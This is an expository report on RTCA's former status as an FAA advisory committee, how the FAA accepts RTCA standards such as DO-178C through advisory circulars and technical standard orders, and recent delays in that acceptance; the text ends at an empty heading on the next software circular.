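# RTCA and the FAA: how RTCA standards become accepted means of compliance, and what that implies for machine learning

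## RTCA as an advisory committee to the FAA, 1976 to 2018

RTCA is a private, not-for-profit US association whose committees write technical standards for aircraft equipment and air traffic systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, relies on many of those standards when it decides whether equipment meets its rules. From 1976 until 29 May 2018, RTCA was also a federal advisory committee to the FAA, so it advised the agency under a written charter and a law on open meetings. It is now an independent standards organisation, and the FAA still takes part in its committees.

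RTCA began in June 1935 as the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, on the initiative of the Department of Commerce. Its original job was to coordinate research on radio aids for aircraft, according to the FAA's *RTCA, Inc. (Utilized as an Advisory Committee)* (2009), one of the charter orders under which RTCA advised the agency. It remained a loose association of agencies and companies until November 1991, when it incorporated and shortened its name to RTCA. By 2009 it had over 400 members, including airlines, avionics makers, pilots' and controllers' unions, universities and foreign aviation authorities. It now has more than 550, according to RTCA's *History*.

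RTCA's European counterpart is EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment. The two run joint committees and publish what RTCA (2022) calls technically equivalent documents, so one standard often has both an RTCA number and a EUROCAE number. EUROCAE is also drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft, but with the engineering society SAE International instead of RTCA. It therefore matters how much the FAA's acceptance of RTCA documents ever depended on RTCA's special status.

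### Regulations and means of compliance

A terrain warning unit alerts pilots when the aircraft is flying towards the ground. The regulations that apply to it are broad. Roughly, the unit must do what its maker intends, and the worse the effects of a failure would be, the rarer that failure must be. Rules of this kind set the required result but not how to prove it. They leave open how many seconds of warning are enough, and which tests or software reviews should convince the FAA.

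A means of compliance is a method that the applicant, the company asking for approval, uses to show that its design meets a regulation. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers and Development of Equivalent Levels* (2014) counts analyses, tests and inspections as such methods, together with the assumptions behind them. The FAA can accept a method without making it compulsory, and it does so mainly through advisory circulars, technical standard orders and issue papers.

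An advisory circular describes a method that the FAA will accept from any applicant. The circular on airborne software, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), is typical in offering "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. An applicant who uses the circular must follow it in all applicable respects, but any applicant can propose a different method instead. The FAA's *AC 20-171* (2011) explained how to seek approval for an alternative to all or part of an RTCA software standard.

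*Technical Standard Order Approvals* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a technical standard order (TSO) as a minimum performance standard for specified articles on civil aircraft, and a TSO authorisation as the FAA's approval of both the design and the production of such an article. Manufacturers commonly use this route for equipment like the terrain warning unit. The FAA issues a TSO for that type of equipment, often citing an RTCA document for the performance figures and tests, and a manufacturer that builds to the TSO applies for an authorisation. The applicant also has a choice here, since an older Department of Transportation notice described a TSO as one of several ways to get an article approved.

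The FAA writes an issue paper for a single project when the design raises a significant question that existing guidance does not settle. The paper records the positions of the agency and the applicant, and the conclusion. The FAA gives a sample about engine mounts. The rule requires mounts near a fire zone to be fireproof, which the regulations define as equivalent to steel, but the manufacturer has used titanium, which may carry less load than steel when hot. In the sample, the FAA calls for a test that exposes the structure to a 2,000-degree flame for 15 minutes while it bears the loads it would meet in flight. This gives the applicant a way to satisfy the regulation without changing it. When the same issue paper is used on many projects, the agency takes this as a sign that the policy is mature enough for an advisory circular.

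### A private committee under a public law

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to increase oversight of the many outside groups that advise federal agencies. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, listed the Act's main requirements in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Drone Advisory Committee* (2021), a case about one of RTCA's committees. A committee needs a charter that states its purpose, duties and budget. A federal official must call or approve each meeting, and one must chair or attend it. The members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints and reach their own judgement, free of improper influence from the agency or any special interest. The public may attend the meetings and read the committee's records, with some exceptions.

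The Act applies to groups that the government has "established or utilized". RTCA was 37 years old when the law passed and the FAA had not created it, so the Act covered it as a "utilized" group. The meaning of "utilized" has changed over time. Under *Definitions*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for the General Services Administration's own committees, an official "utilizes" an outside group by adopting it as a preferred source of advice. Court rulings favored a narrower reading, and in January 2000 the government proposed in the Federal Register to adopt it for all agencies. By the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), an agency utilized a committee only if it exercised "actual management or control" over the committee's operation.

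RTCA was a private corporation with its own board and dues-paying members, so calling it an advisory committee is a little odd. RTCA and the FAA handled the matter by agreement. In 2009 the FAA recorded that RTCA had consented to its "utilization" and had pledged to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act in the activities that the charter covered. The Act did not apply to the rest of RTCA's business, so its Policy Board, for example, could meet in private.

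According to RTCA's *Standards Development Organization* (2019), RTCA was first designated an advisory committee in 1975, under the Federal Communications Commission, and was transferred to the FAA a year later. The Federal Register's *RTCA Federal Advisory Committee* (2015) states that the FAA, as the main government user of RTCA's products, took over sponsorship on behalf of all the agencies on 2 January 1976. In 2015 the FAA Administrator was the committee's sponsor, and seven other agencies also used it.

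### What the charters let RTCA do

The FAA renewed the arrangement through a series of orders, all numbered 1110.77 but with a different letter each time. The FAA's *RTCA, Inc. (Utilized as an Advisory Committee)* (2015) divided RTCA's recommendations into two categories. One was broad advice on policy and investment, such as which parts of the air traffic system to modernise first. The other was minimum performance standards, reports and guidance documents for the FAA to use in regulatory decisions and rulemaking.

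RTCA's Program Management Committee ran the standards work. It had about 19 members, met quarterly, and set up a special committee whenever government or industry identified a need. The 2015 list had 20 special committees, on subjects from satellite navigation to lithium batteries, including SC-231, which dealt with terrain warning systems. The Program Management Committee approved each special committee's terms of reference and chair. It then reviewed the draft document, which it could approve, change, send back or reject.

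The rules required RTCA to do this work in public. Notice of each meeting had to appear in the Federal Register 15 days ahead, anyone could attend and speak within reasonable limits, and RTCA had to publish minutes. The FAA's *RTCA Charter* (September 2017) also required RTCA to post documents on the web during their final round of review and comment. Finished standards were less freely available, though the public could inspect or buy them.

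RTCA's process ended in a recommendation. If SC-231 finished a standard for terrain warning units and the Program Management Committee approved it, a manufacturer could build to it the next day, but the FAA would not yet have agreed to accept it. The FAA first had to cite the document in a TSO or a circular, or agree to it in an issue paper for one project. In 2015 the FAA stated that government practice used RTCA standards "with or without change", which leaves the agency free to amend them. It also barred the committee from helping to review safety and certification issues that are inherently governmental, so RTCA could write a test for terrain warning units but had no say in whether a particular company's unit had passed. The FAA's *RTCA, Inc. (Utilized as an advisory committee)* (April 2017) is blunter, describing RTCA and its subcommittees as "solely advisory".

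RTCA's advisory status never turned a document into a means of compliance. The best evidence may be the software circular, in which the FAA recognises the EUROCAE and RTCA versions of the same standard as equivalent, even though EUROCAE was never an advisory committee to the FAA.

Practice was sometimes looser than the charters. In *Report on FAA's Use of RTCA, Inc. as an Advisory Committee*, an audit for the Transportation Department's inspector general, Stefani (2000) found that the FAA had adopted RTCA's advice on several modernisation programmes with little or no change. For one programme, a $722 million package of tools for air traffic controllers, RTCA had recommended the sites, the rough timetable and specific brands. Stefani concluded that the line between giving advice and managing programmes had blurred. His complaint concerned policy advice about what the government should buy,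 and he made no such complaint about technical standards.

### The case for the arrangement

The obvious argument for using RTCA is expertise. The people who know how terrain warning units fail mostly work for the companies that build, install and fly them, and a regulator that wrote every test alone would have to hire many of them or do without. RTCA got them as volunteers, and their employers paid for their participation. RTCA also says its structure lets competitors meet in a way that is consistent with US antitrust law.

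The arrangement also cost the government little. Stefani reports that the FAA paid RTCA $330,000 in 1999, about 24% of its operating revenue, which implies a total of roughly $1.4 million. Members' dues were the main source. Later figures are harder to compare because they measure different things. In 2009 the FAA estimated its average annual cost of taking part at $400,000, including a share of salaries. In 2015 it capped its funding of RTCA's operating costs at $1.1 million a year, and the FAA's *RTCA, Inc. (Utilized as an Advisory Committee)* (2016) raised the cap to $1.5 million for the second year, partly to pay for a new committee on drones. In 2017 the cap fell to $750,000. These sums were small for standards on some 20 subjects, and they also paid for the policy committees.

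The third benefit was agreement across borders. Manufacturers that sell in both Europe and America prefer to pass one test rather than two, and joint work with EUROCAE made that possible for many kinds of equipment. Airlines wanted this too, and IATA (2016), the international airline association, announced that it had joined RTCA and EUROCAE to strengthen links between American and European standards work. RTCA also helped prepare US positions for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation.

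### The objection that industry writes its own tests

A company that helps set a minimum standard could have reason to set it low or to match it to its existing product. Stefani's audit, which Congress ordered, is the fullest official treatment of this problem. The members of RTCA's Policy Board and of its committees on "Free Flight", an air traffic modernisation effort, came largely from airlines and equipment makers that stood to benefit from the recommendations. Neither RTCA nor the FAA required them to disclose conflicts of interest. Much of the real deliberation happened in a closed committee and four closed working groups, and the public committee above them almost always adopted the results with little discussion.

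The audit also raised the opposite concern, that the FAA seemed to be advising itself, because its employees held 47 of the 159 seats on the Policy Board and the Free Flight bodies and had full votes. The FAA had briefly withdrawn from RTCA in the 1960s for this reason.

Stefani distinguished all this from the traditional special committees, which met in public and whose work on technical standards was described in the audit as valuable. The FAA agreed with the recommendations, and the 2009 charter includes most of them. FAA officials sat as non-voting members and, with rare exceptions, could not chair a committee. Appointed members had to declare their affiliations on a form. RTCA's president and senior FAA officials reviewed the balance of the main committees every year, and no committee could send recommendations directly to an FAA programme office.

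These safeguards disclosed members' interests but did not remove them. The Defense Department and NASA treated their committee members as special government employees, who must file financial disclosures and obey conflict-of-interest law. RTCA's appointed members stayed "representatives", whose job was to speak for a particular interest. Balance was also limited, as the FAA's 2015 list of interests on the main modernisation committee includes labour and environmental interests but no passengers' group. Special committees were open to outsiders with relevant expertise, but since employers paid for the time, regular attendance must have been easier for a large avionics firm than for a university or a charity.

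In 2018 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued under the openness rules for the drone committee's records. According to People For the American Way, EPIC noted in its complaint that well over half the committee's members had ties to the drone business and that none came from a privacy or consumer group. EPIC (2021) reports that the suit forced the release of hundreds of pages. But the D.C. Circuit held, by two votes to one, that papers the subgroups had never sent to the committee could be withheld, because the subgroups advised the committee and not the FAA. The majority relied on minutes in which the committee sent proposals back for more work, which showed that it did not automatically approve them. The dissenting judge thought this reasoning would make the law easy to evade. The case concerned policy advice, but special committees also drafted through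 working groups that reported to them, and the same reasoning would presumably have covered drafts the working groups had not shared.

A better answer to the objection is that no company had to use an RTCA standard, so incumbents could not lock out a rival that had another way to show compliance. The FAA also decided, after publication, whether to accept a standard, change it or take no action on it. That decision was the agency's main formal safeguard against a weak standard once its officials had given up their votes inside RTCA.

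## How the FAA came to accept DO-178C, 1982 to 2017

RTCA has published four editions of DO-178, its standard for the software in aircraft equipment. The FAA accepted each of them through an advisory circular in the AC 20-115 series. In 2017 it issued a fifth circular, AC 20-115D, to revise its terms for accepting the latest edition, DO-178C.

| Edition | Date of edition | FAA circular | Date of circular | Gap |
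|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | November 1981 or January 1982 | AC 20-115 | 3 September 1982 | 8 to 10 months |
| DO-178A | March 1985 | AC 20-115A | 12 August 1986 | 17 months |
| DO-178B | 1 December 1992 | AC 20-115B | 11 January 1993 | 6 weeks |
| DO-178C | 13 December 2011 | AC 20-115C | 19 July 2013 | 19 months |
| DO-178C | 13 December 2011 | AC 20-115D | 21 July 2017 | revision only |

The sources give different dates for the first edition of DO-178. The FAA's original circular dates it to November 1981, and RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* also gives 1981, but the FAA's 2017 circular gives January 1982.

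The FAA did not take longer to accept the editions that changed more. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, describes DO-178B as a complete rewrite. The FAA accepted it within six weeks, in *Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautic, Inc. Document RTCA/DO-178B* (1993). DO-178C was a much lighter revision. A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee worked on it from March 2005 to November 2011, under instructions to stay compatible with DO-178B where it could. Some members wanted to require a safety case, a structured argument that the finished product is safe. *What is DO-178C?*, by the software tool maker AdaCore, says the committee decided to change as little as necessary. The FAA then took 19 months to accept DO-178C.

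Part of the explanation may be that the FAA had more to write. Its first two circulars are about a page long and do little more than offer the standard as one way of getting software approved. The FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), AC 20-115C, runs to about a dozen pages because it also had to cover four new companion documents and three decades of software approved under older editions. But the FAA's *Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics Document RTCA/DO-178A* (1986) was one of the short circulars and still took 17 months, so drafting can't fully explain the delay. Applicants also did not necessarily have to wait, since a company could presumably have used DO-178C for a single project before July 2013 if the FAA agreed.

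### How DO-178C works

The process starts with a safety assessment of the whole system, done outside DO-178C. Engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software malfunctioned. The worst outcome determines the software level, which determines the objectives the applicant must meet. The severity categories in the table below come from *DesCert* (2022), and the counts and coverage rules from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

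| Software level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect | 0 | None |

An objective is a required result, such as accurate and consistent software requirements. An activity is work that achieves the result, such as a review, and the evidence is the record of that work. Applicants have to meet every objective for their software's level, but they may propose activities other than those DO-178C suggests.

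The largest step is from Level D to Level C. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of the reasoning behind each level, a Level D applicant mainly has to show that the software requirements reflect what the system needs and that the finished program satisfies them. A Level C applicant must also justify the steps in between, including the detailed design and the source code. Levels B and A together add only nine objectives, but they demand more independence (checks by someone other than the author). Level B requires an independent check for twelve objectives that Level C already includes.

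All this shows that the software meets its requirements, but not that it is safe. A developer can meet every objective and still deliver unsafe software if the safety assessment assigns the software too low a level or the system requirements specify something dangerous. Holloway and Graydon think the method is justified in aviation because a separate safety process is supposed to catch such mistakes, but they doubt whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more functions.

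### Requirements traceability and structural coverage

Suppose a warning unit must alert the pilots if they are about to hit the ground with the wheels up. The software requirement might be to sound an alarm if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is either below 500 feet or descending fast.

Requirements traceability means recording the links between each requirement, the broader requirement it came from, and the design, code and tests that follow from it. If a requirement has no code linked to it, the programmers have probably forgotten it. Code that traces to no requirement may do something nobody asked for. The links need not reach the source code at Level D, according to *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020).

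Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Testers write tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the program ran. Code that never ran suggests a missing requirement or unspecified behaviour, as *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains.

For the alarm, statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, so a single test that sets off the alarm may be enough. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both ways, which takes two tests. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and here that takes four:

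1. Gear up, below 500 feet, not descending fast: the alarm sounds.
2. The same, but with the gear down: silence.
3. Gear up, above 500 feet, not descending fast: silence.
4. The same as the third, but descending fast: the alarm sounds.

If the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the alarm would sound only if the aircraft was both low and descending fast. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, would achieve decision coverage but miss the error. The first MC/DC test would catch it, because the alarm would stay silent.

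The extra assurance is expensive. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) cites an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Neither traceability nor structural coverage applies well to a trained neural network, as *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) illustrates.

### What the FAA accepts under AC 20-115D

The FAA lists AC 20-115D as active. An applicant that chooses to comply through the circular must follow all of it. For example, the applicant cannot claim to use DO-178C for Level A software while leaving out MC/DC, unless the FAA agrees to an alternative.

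The circular covers DO-178C and four companion documents. DO-330 deals with software tools, which matter because a faulty tool can put an error into the aircraft's software or fail to detect one. The other three are supplements, which add, remove or change objectives for particular techniques. DO-331 is for model-based development, in which engineers describe the software in a precise model, usually a graphical one, and tools generate code from it. DO-332 is for object-oriented programming, whose flexibility makes it harder to establish what a program will do before it runs. DO-333 is for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program has some property. These methods can replace certain tests. An applicant cannot use a supplement without DO-178C.

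In 2013 the FAA recognised these documents only under their RTCA numbers, and it added the EUROCAE versions in 2017.

The applicant sends the FAA only a small part of its records, mainly a plan for how it will meet the objectives, an index that identifies the exact version of the software, and a summary of what it did. The applicant must provide the rest, including test results and review records, if the FAA asks. Even if the FAA decides not to take part in a project's software review, the applicant still has to do all the work.

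A company with established DO-178B processes can keep using them for new software if it meets six criteria:

1. The processes have no known deficiencies, such as unresolved audit findings.
2. The company has already used them for software in a certified product, at the same level or a higher one.
3. If it uses models, object-oriented programming or formal methods, the FAA has accepted its processes for them on an earlier certified project.
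4. The same is true of its processes for configuration data, which adjust how the software behaves. If it has no such processes, it must set them up under DO-178C.
5. It makes no significant changes to its processes or development environment.
6. It does not intend to declare that the software satisfies DO-178C.

A company that fails any of these conditions should move to DO-178C, as should anyone setting up new processes. The list replaced a looser arrangement from 2013, when the FAA recommended that companies upgrade but said it might continue to accept DO-178B with project-specific issue papers. The FAA had been using those papers to deal with gaps and ambiguities in DO-178B. By 2017 it had learned enough from individual projects to write general rules.

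The circular also lets older software keep its original approval if it has a good service record, an adequate level and no changes. A company that wants to change the software must first analyse what the change could affect. It can then usually work to the edition under which the FAA first approved the software, provided that it has maintained its plans and tools and does not claim compliance with DO-178C.

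The FAA relaxed some of these rules between the two circulars, though both covered the same edition of the standard. In 2013, software built to Level 2 of DO-178A could normally serve only as Level C or D. It could serve as Level B only if the FAA had previously accepted it as equivalent. By 2017, the FAA accepted Level 2 software for Level B as well.

### Accepting a standard with additions

The FAA can also add to a standard when accepting it, as it did in AC 20-115D. RTCA's text stays the same, but the applicant has to meet the FAA's additions too.

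One addition concerns field-loadable software, which airline staff can install without removing the equipment from the aircraft. The developer should protect the software against corruption or partial loading, let staff verify the part number after installation, and prevent anyone from accidentally starting the loading function in flight. Another addition concerns user-modifiable software, parts of which an operator may change. The developer should build the modifiable part to at least its assigned software level.

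The FAA also clarified a passage of DO-331 about how much simulation can replace review. Running a model may reveal errors that a reviewer would otherwise find by reading it. The 2017 circular requires the applicant to name each objective it wants to meet through simulation and to justify in detail how the simulation fully meets it. The 2013 version set a harder test for applicants who combined simulation with review. They had to show that they would find every error that review and analysis alone could find.

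Since the first circular in 1982, the FAA has reserved the power to publish its own rules for how serious a failure must be to require a given software level. Those rules override the corresponding part of DO-178.

### Agreement with Europe

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, publishes its own counterpart to the circular. In 2013 it considered copying the whole standard into its guidance but decided against it, partly because this might infringe copyright, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2013/026/R* (2013). It referred to the documents instead, as the FAA does. Some companies asked EASA to wait for the FAA's text and copy it. EASA declined and published its own version in September 2013, eight weeks after the FAA. EASA considered the two versions technically equivalent, except that its rules on older editions were more precise, while the FAA left more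 to the discretion of applicants and inspectors.

The regulators removed most of that difference in 2017. Aviation Today reports that EASA, the FAA and industry groups worked on the next version for two years and held a joint public consultation. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) contains the same six criteria for DO-178B processes as the American version, and the same additions on loadable and modifiable software. EASA called the two texts technically identical, though the documents state only that they agree "as far as practicable". EASA's version does spell out that an alternative method must give an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for each product or article.

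### Why most applicants use a voluntary method

In practice, many engineers treat DO-178 as compulsory. Hayhurst and Veerhusen write that safety-critical airliner software "must achieve" MC/DC, and Electronic Design's *DO-178B* (2003) calls that edition the US "de facto standard". *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) says that aviation authorities around the world use DO-178C, although the research team had to join RTCA to read it.

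One reason is that the FAA organised its own work around the standard. *Software Approval Guidelines*, an FAA order to its certification staff, helped staff ensure that applicants' processes met the DO-178B objectives, so an applicant whose plan followed DO-178B could anticipate their questions. Many TSOs also cited a particular edition of DO-178, which could slow down applicants who wanted to use a newer one. In 2013, a manufacturer working to a TSO that specified DO-178B had to request a deviation to use DO-178C.

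The other reason is the burden on anyone who departs from the standard. Under the FAA's AC 20-171, its 2011 circular on alternatives to DO-178B, the applicant must show that its alternative gives the same level of assurance as DO-178B. It has to assess the safety of the system, explain how its process finds and corrects errors, and support its case with research findings, industry practice or other evidence. It should get the FAA's agreement before it starts, because a late proposal can delay the project. The agency would normally record the terms in an issue paper. Even if the FAA agrees, other countries' regulators may not, which is a serious risk for a company that sells worldwide.

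The applicant must also describe the intent of each objective it wants to replace and show that its own method meets that intent. This is difficult because, as Holloway and Graydon found, DO-178C and its supporting material often don't explain why a set of objectives is sufficient. When the committee tried to write a full rationale, its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about why, and disagreed even more about which levels each should apply to. An applicant who proposes an alternative has to give the FAA an answer to those questions for every objective it replaces, which it would not have to do if it followed DO-178C.

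## From published standard to FAA acceptance since 2018

RTCA's advisory role ended in stages. The FAA renewed the charter for two years in 2015, but the April 2017 charter and the next one each lasted only six months, and the last ran from 29 March to 29 May 2018. The FAA's *Defendants' Exhibit 1* (2018), a set of charters that the government filed in the EPIC lawsuit, shows no matching cut in monthly funding. The 2017 cap of $750,000 covered six months and the last charter allowed $250,000 for two months, both the same monthly rate as in 2016.

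RTCA knew that its two-month renewal as a federal advisory committee would be the last. *Special Message from RTCA Chairman, Craig Fuller* refers to a message of 23 March 2018 in which the FAA's acting deputy administrator announced that the Department of Transportation and the FAA would no longer use RTCA as an advisory committee. The Federal Register carried notice of the renewal a week later. Fuller gives no reason for the decision, but Carey's Aviation Week report, *RTCA Status As 'Federal Advisory Committee' To FAA Ends*, attributes it to the Trump administration's government-wide review of advisory committees. None of these accounts suggests that the FAA was unhappy with RTCA's technical standards.

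The FAA took over the policy work, announcing in the Federal Register (2018) that it was setting up its own committees on air traffic modernisation and drones for two years under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. RTCA kept the technical standards and relaunched itself on 30 May as an independent standards organisation. The Act's openness rules therefore still covered the policy advice, which had drawn most of the complaints, but no longer covered the standards.

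### What RTCA no longer has to do

In a set of questions and answers, RTCA (2018) told members that little would change. Plenaries (full committee meetings) would stay open to the public, and working groups would stay closed to non-members. Plenary agendas would appear on RTCA's website instead of in the Federal Register. A year later, RTCA reported that it still voluntarily followed the Act's rules on records and meetings, which it called ironic. RTCA also opens some final drafts to public comment. It did so for a report on radio interference with weather radar, but no member of the public commented, according to its *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025).

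So the practical loss may be small, but nobody outside RTCA can enforce a voluntary policy. EPIC sued under the Act for the drone committee's records, but it would have no such claim to a standards committee's records today.

The FAA also lost some formal control. A federal official used to call each RTCA committee meeting and could adjourn it. The committees now have a government authorized representative (GAR) instead, usually from the FAA, who speaks for the government but lacks those legal powers.

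RTCA's duties to other agencies changed too. In early 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, sent recommendations to RTCA's Program Management Committee. According to the *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026), RTCA's president, Carol Huegel, told the committee in March that RTCA had received an NTSB recommendation years earlier, when it was an advisory committee, but that as an independent body it "is not required to respond to recommendations". She said RTCA would respond anyway by telling the NTSB the status of ACAS Xr, a collision avoidance standard still in draft.

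### The law on consensus standards

The FAA's use of RTCA standards now rests on the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead has to explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies. The Act also requires agencies to take part in these bodies when doing so serves the public interest and fits their missions and budgets.

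OMB's Circular A-119, revised in 2016, explains how agencies should use voluntary consensus standards. It defines a voluntary consensus body by its procedures: openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and decisions by general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. Agency staff can join committees and vote, but they should not dominate the proceedings, and their participation does not commit the agency to accept the result.

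This gives RTCA a reason to keep its meetings open, since a closed body might no longer qualify. But the law does not give RTCA priority over SAE International or any other consensus body, and it lets the FAA reject a standard that does not meet its needs.

### The route today

The FAA or industry can ask RTCA for a new standard. RTCA requires that more than one manufacturer take part and that the standard serve a purpose, such as showing compliance with a regulation. The Program Management Committee then approves terms of reference, which set the scope, the documents and the deadlines, and the FAA names a representative. The process can stall at the start. In December 2025, for example, RTCA had four letters of support for a committee on distance measuring equipment, a radio navigation aid, but no volunteers to lead it.

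The special committee often drafts standards with a EUROCAE working group. Each organisation approves its own terms of reference, so either can delay the other. In December 2025 the Program Management Committee put off approving a new data communications committee until EUROCAE had approved the matching terms. In March it moved a standard for monitoring take-off performance to June 2027 to match EUROCAE's schedule.

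When the draft is ready, RTCA gives it a number and sends it out for final review and comment. Reviewers can register a formal objection, called a "non-concur". DO-409, a standard for showing navigation information on electronic maps and charts, received one, which its committee resolved. DO-410, on controlling drones over cellular networks, received 11. RTCA had hoped to approve DO-410 in March 2026, but the committee was still working through comments from EUROCAE and EASA.

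The Program Management Committee approved DO-409 unanimously on 10 March 2026. An FAA representative sits on the committee and proposes and seconds motions, but a vote to publish does not bind the agency.

The FAA had started planning its own documents for DO-409 before the vote. A member from the avionics maker Garmin said DO-409 was the first RTCA document he knew of that would support two TSOs. In its June status report, the FAA (2026) scheduled the first TSO, a revision of the one for maps that show the aircraft's own position, for 2 July 2027. It scheduled the second, a new TSO for electronic charts, for 30 September 2027. It also scheduled a circular, which it lists under a revision of DO-409, for 30 June 2028.

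The FAA normally invites public comment on draft circulars and TSOs before issuing them. Its draft TSO for drone "detect and avoid" systems, which keep drones clear of other aircraft, was open for comment until 31 December 2025, and the agency signed it in February. People who never attended an RTCA meeting can object during the comment period, though by then the technical choices are hard to change.

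### What the FAA can do with a finished standard

The FAA reports at each quarterly meeting on what it plans to do with RTCA's documents. Many equipment standards, such as those for weather radar, need both a TSO for the manufacturer and a circular for the installer, who has to show that the aircraft still meets the rules.

For some documents, the FAA plans to use only issue papers. One is DO-400, which covers how a drone should behave when it loses its control link. In December 2025 the FAA was still considering how to use DO-400 but was open to applicants proposing it as a means of compliance (FAA, 2025).

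The FAA can also accept a standard through an issue paper while a circular is pending. RTCA published DO-356A, on protecting aircraft systems from cyberattack, in June 2018. Eight years later, the FAA still has no date for the circular that would give the standard general acceptance, because it intends to release the circular with a new cybersecurity rule. The agency has accepted DO-356A in issue papers for individual applicants, as a way to meet special conditions, the extra requirements it sets for designs with unusual features.

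The FAA can also decline to cite a document. In 2025 it told RTCA that it would not reference DO-357A, a user guide to environmental testing, or DO-383A, which covers a type of data link. These decisions are not always final. By June 2026 the FAA had listed DO-383A for a future circular.

### How long acceptance takes

The table gives examples from the FAA's June 2026 report, with the dates planned a year earlier where there were any. Those earlier dates come from another FAA (2026) report, which is from June 2025 despite the 2026 in its header.

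| Standard | Subject | RTCA publication | FAA document | Date planned in June 2025 | Date planned in June 2026 | Publication to latest planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-262G | Satellite communications | 25 September 2025 | TSO-C159f | None | 28 July 2026 | 10 months |
| DO-409 | Electronic maps and charts | 10 March 2026 | TSO-C165c | 30 June 2026 | 2 July 2027 | 16 months |
| DO-220B | Weather radar | 23 June 2023 | AC 20-182B | 6 November 2026 | 17 September 2027 | 4 years 3 months |
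| DO-386 | Collision avoidance for drones | 17 December 2020 | New circular | None | 26 June 2028 | 7 years 6 months |
| DO-311A | Rechargeable lithium batteries | 19 December 2017 | AC 20-184A | 11 March 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 9 years |

The shorter gaps are similar to the 19 months the FAA took to accept DO-178C. The longer ones make the typical delay look worse than it is, because the list covers only pending items. The FAA removes an item once it has issued the TSO or circular, so slow decisions stay on the list for years and are overrepresented.

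Including the completed items gives a more balanced picture. In March the FAA (2026) reported that it had signed a TSO for air-to-air radar on 24 February 2026, 11 months after RTCA published the standard. Some of the worst cases are also partly finished. The FAA cited DO-386 in a TSO in February 2026, a little over five years after publication, so the seven-and-a-half-year figure applies only to the circular. It issued the weather radar TSO in July 2025, about two years after RTCA published DO-220B.

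The reports also contain mistakes. For example, the December 2025 report dates DO-282C, on aircraft position broadcasts, to March 2025 but the FAA's related TSO to March 2023. Individual gaps are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

### How far the dates slipped

Fourteen planned circulars had a firm date in both June reports, and all of them slipped, by two and a half months to two years. The median slip was about ten months, so in a year the typical circular got only about two months closer to publication. The federal shutdown in autumn 2025 can explain perhaps six weeks of the delay.

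The FAA delayed the circular on positioning and navigation systems the most, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. The circular on data link systems, which is meant to cover seven published documents, moved from June 2026 to December 2026 and then to May 2027. The December 2025 report described it as "progressing for publication as scheduled", although the schedule had already moved by five months.

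The FAA's record on TSOs was better but mixed. It finished at least three ahead of its June 2025 plan: the weather radar TSO about four months early, and those for air-to-air radar and for detect and avoid systems more than five months early. But the TSO for electronic maps slipped by a year, and two TSOs for helicopter terrain warning systems, one for flights over land and one for offshore flights, slipped by 18 months to June 2028. RTCA published the latest version of the offshore standard in May 2022, so manufacturers would wait six years for a TSO that cites it.

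### Why circulars take longer

At the March 2026 meeting, the member from Garmin asked why the FAA was late with circulars on installing equipment that already had new TSOs, and said the delay could cause inefficiency. Rob Bouza of the FAA answered that circulars take the agency longer to publish, and the minutes record no further explanation.

The status reports suggest that some delays occur because the FAA often covers several standards in one circular, so the slowest can hold up the rest. By December 2025, the FAA had finished the main text of its circular on aeronautical databases but was waiting for DO-409 before adding an appendix. This delayed guidance on DO-394, which RTCA had published in June 2022. The circular is now due in September 2027.

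The circular for DO-386 is also meant to cover DO-365D, the next edition of the detect and avoid standard. RTCA has delayed DO-365D to align it with ACAS Xr, the collision avoidance standard that the NTSB was asking about. The FAA could issue a circular for DO-386 now and revise it later, but applicants would then face two versions in quick succession. In other cases the agency is waiting for a regulation, as with cybersecurity, or has not decided whether to skip an edition. For example, it could base a TSO for new satellite navigation receivers on DO-401A, due in 2027, or wait for the revision after that.

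RTCA is also behind schedule. Huegel told the March meeting that RTCA had forecast 27 publications for each of 2024 and 2025, but produced 20 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. That is about 70% of the forecast over the two years. She said RTCA was tracking its committees' progress more closely to reduce the risk of "overpromising and under delivering". One of its most urgent projects, a standard for radar altimeters that can tolerate interference from nearby radio signals, was short of experts to validate the draft because they were busy with related work elsewhere in the industry. The gaps in the table are measured from publication, so they exclude these delays.

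### The next software circular

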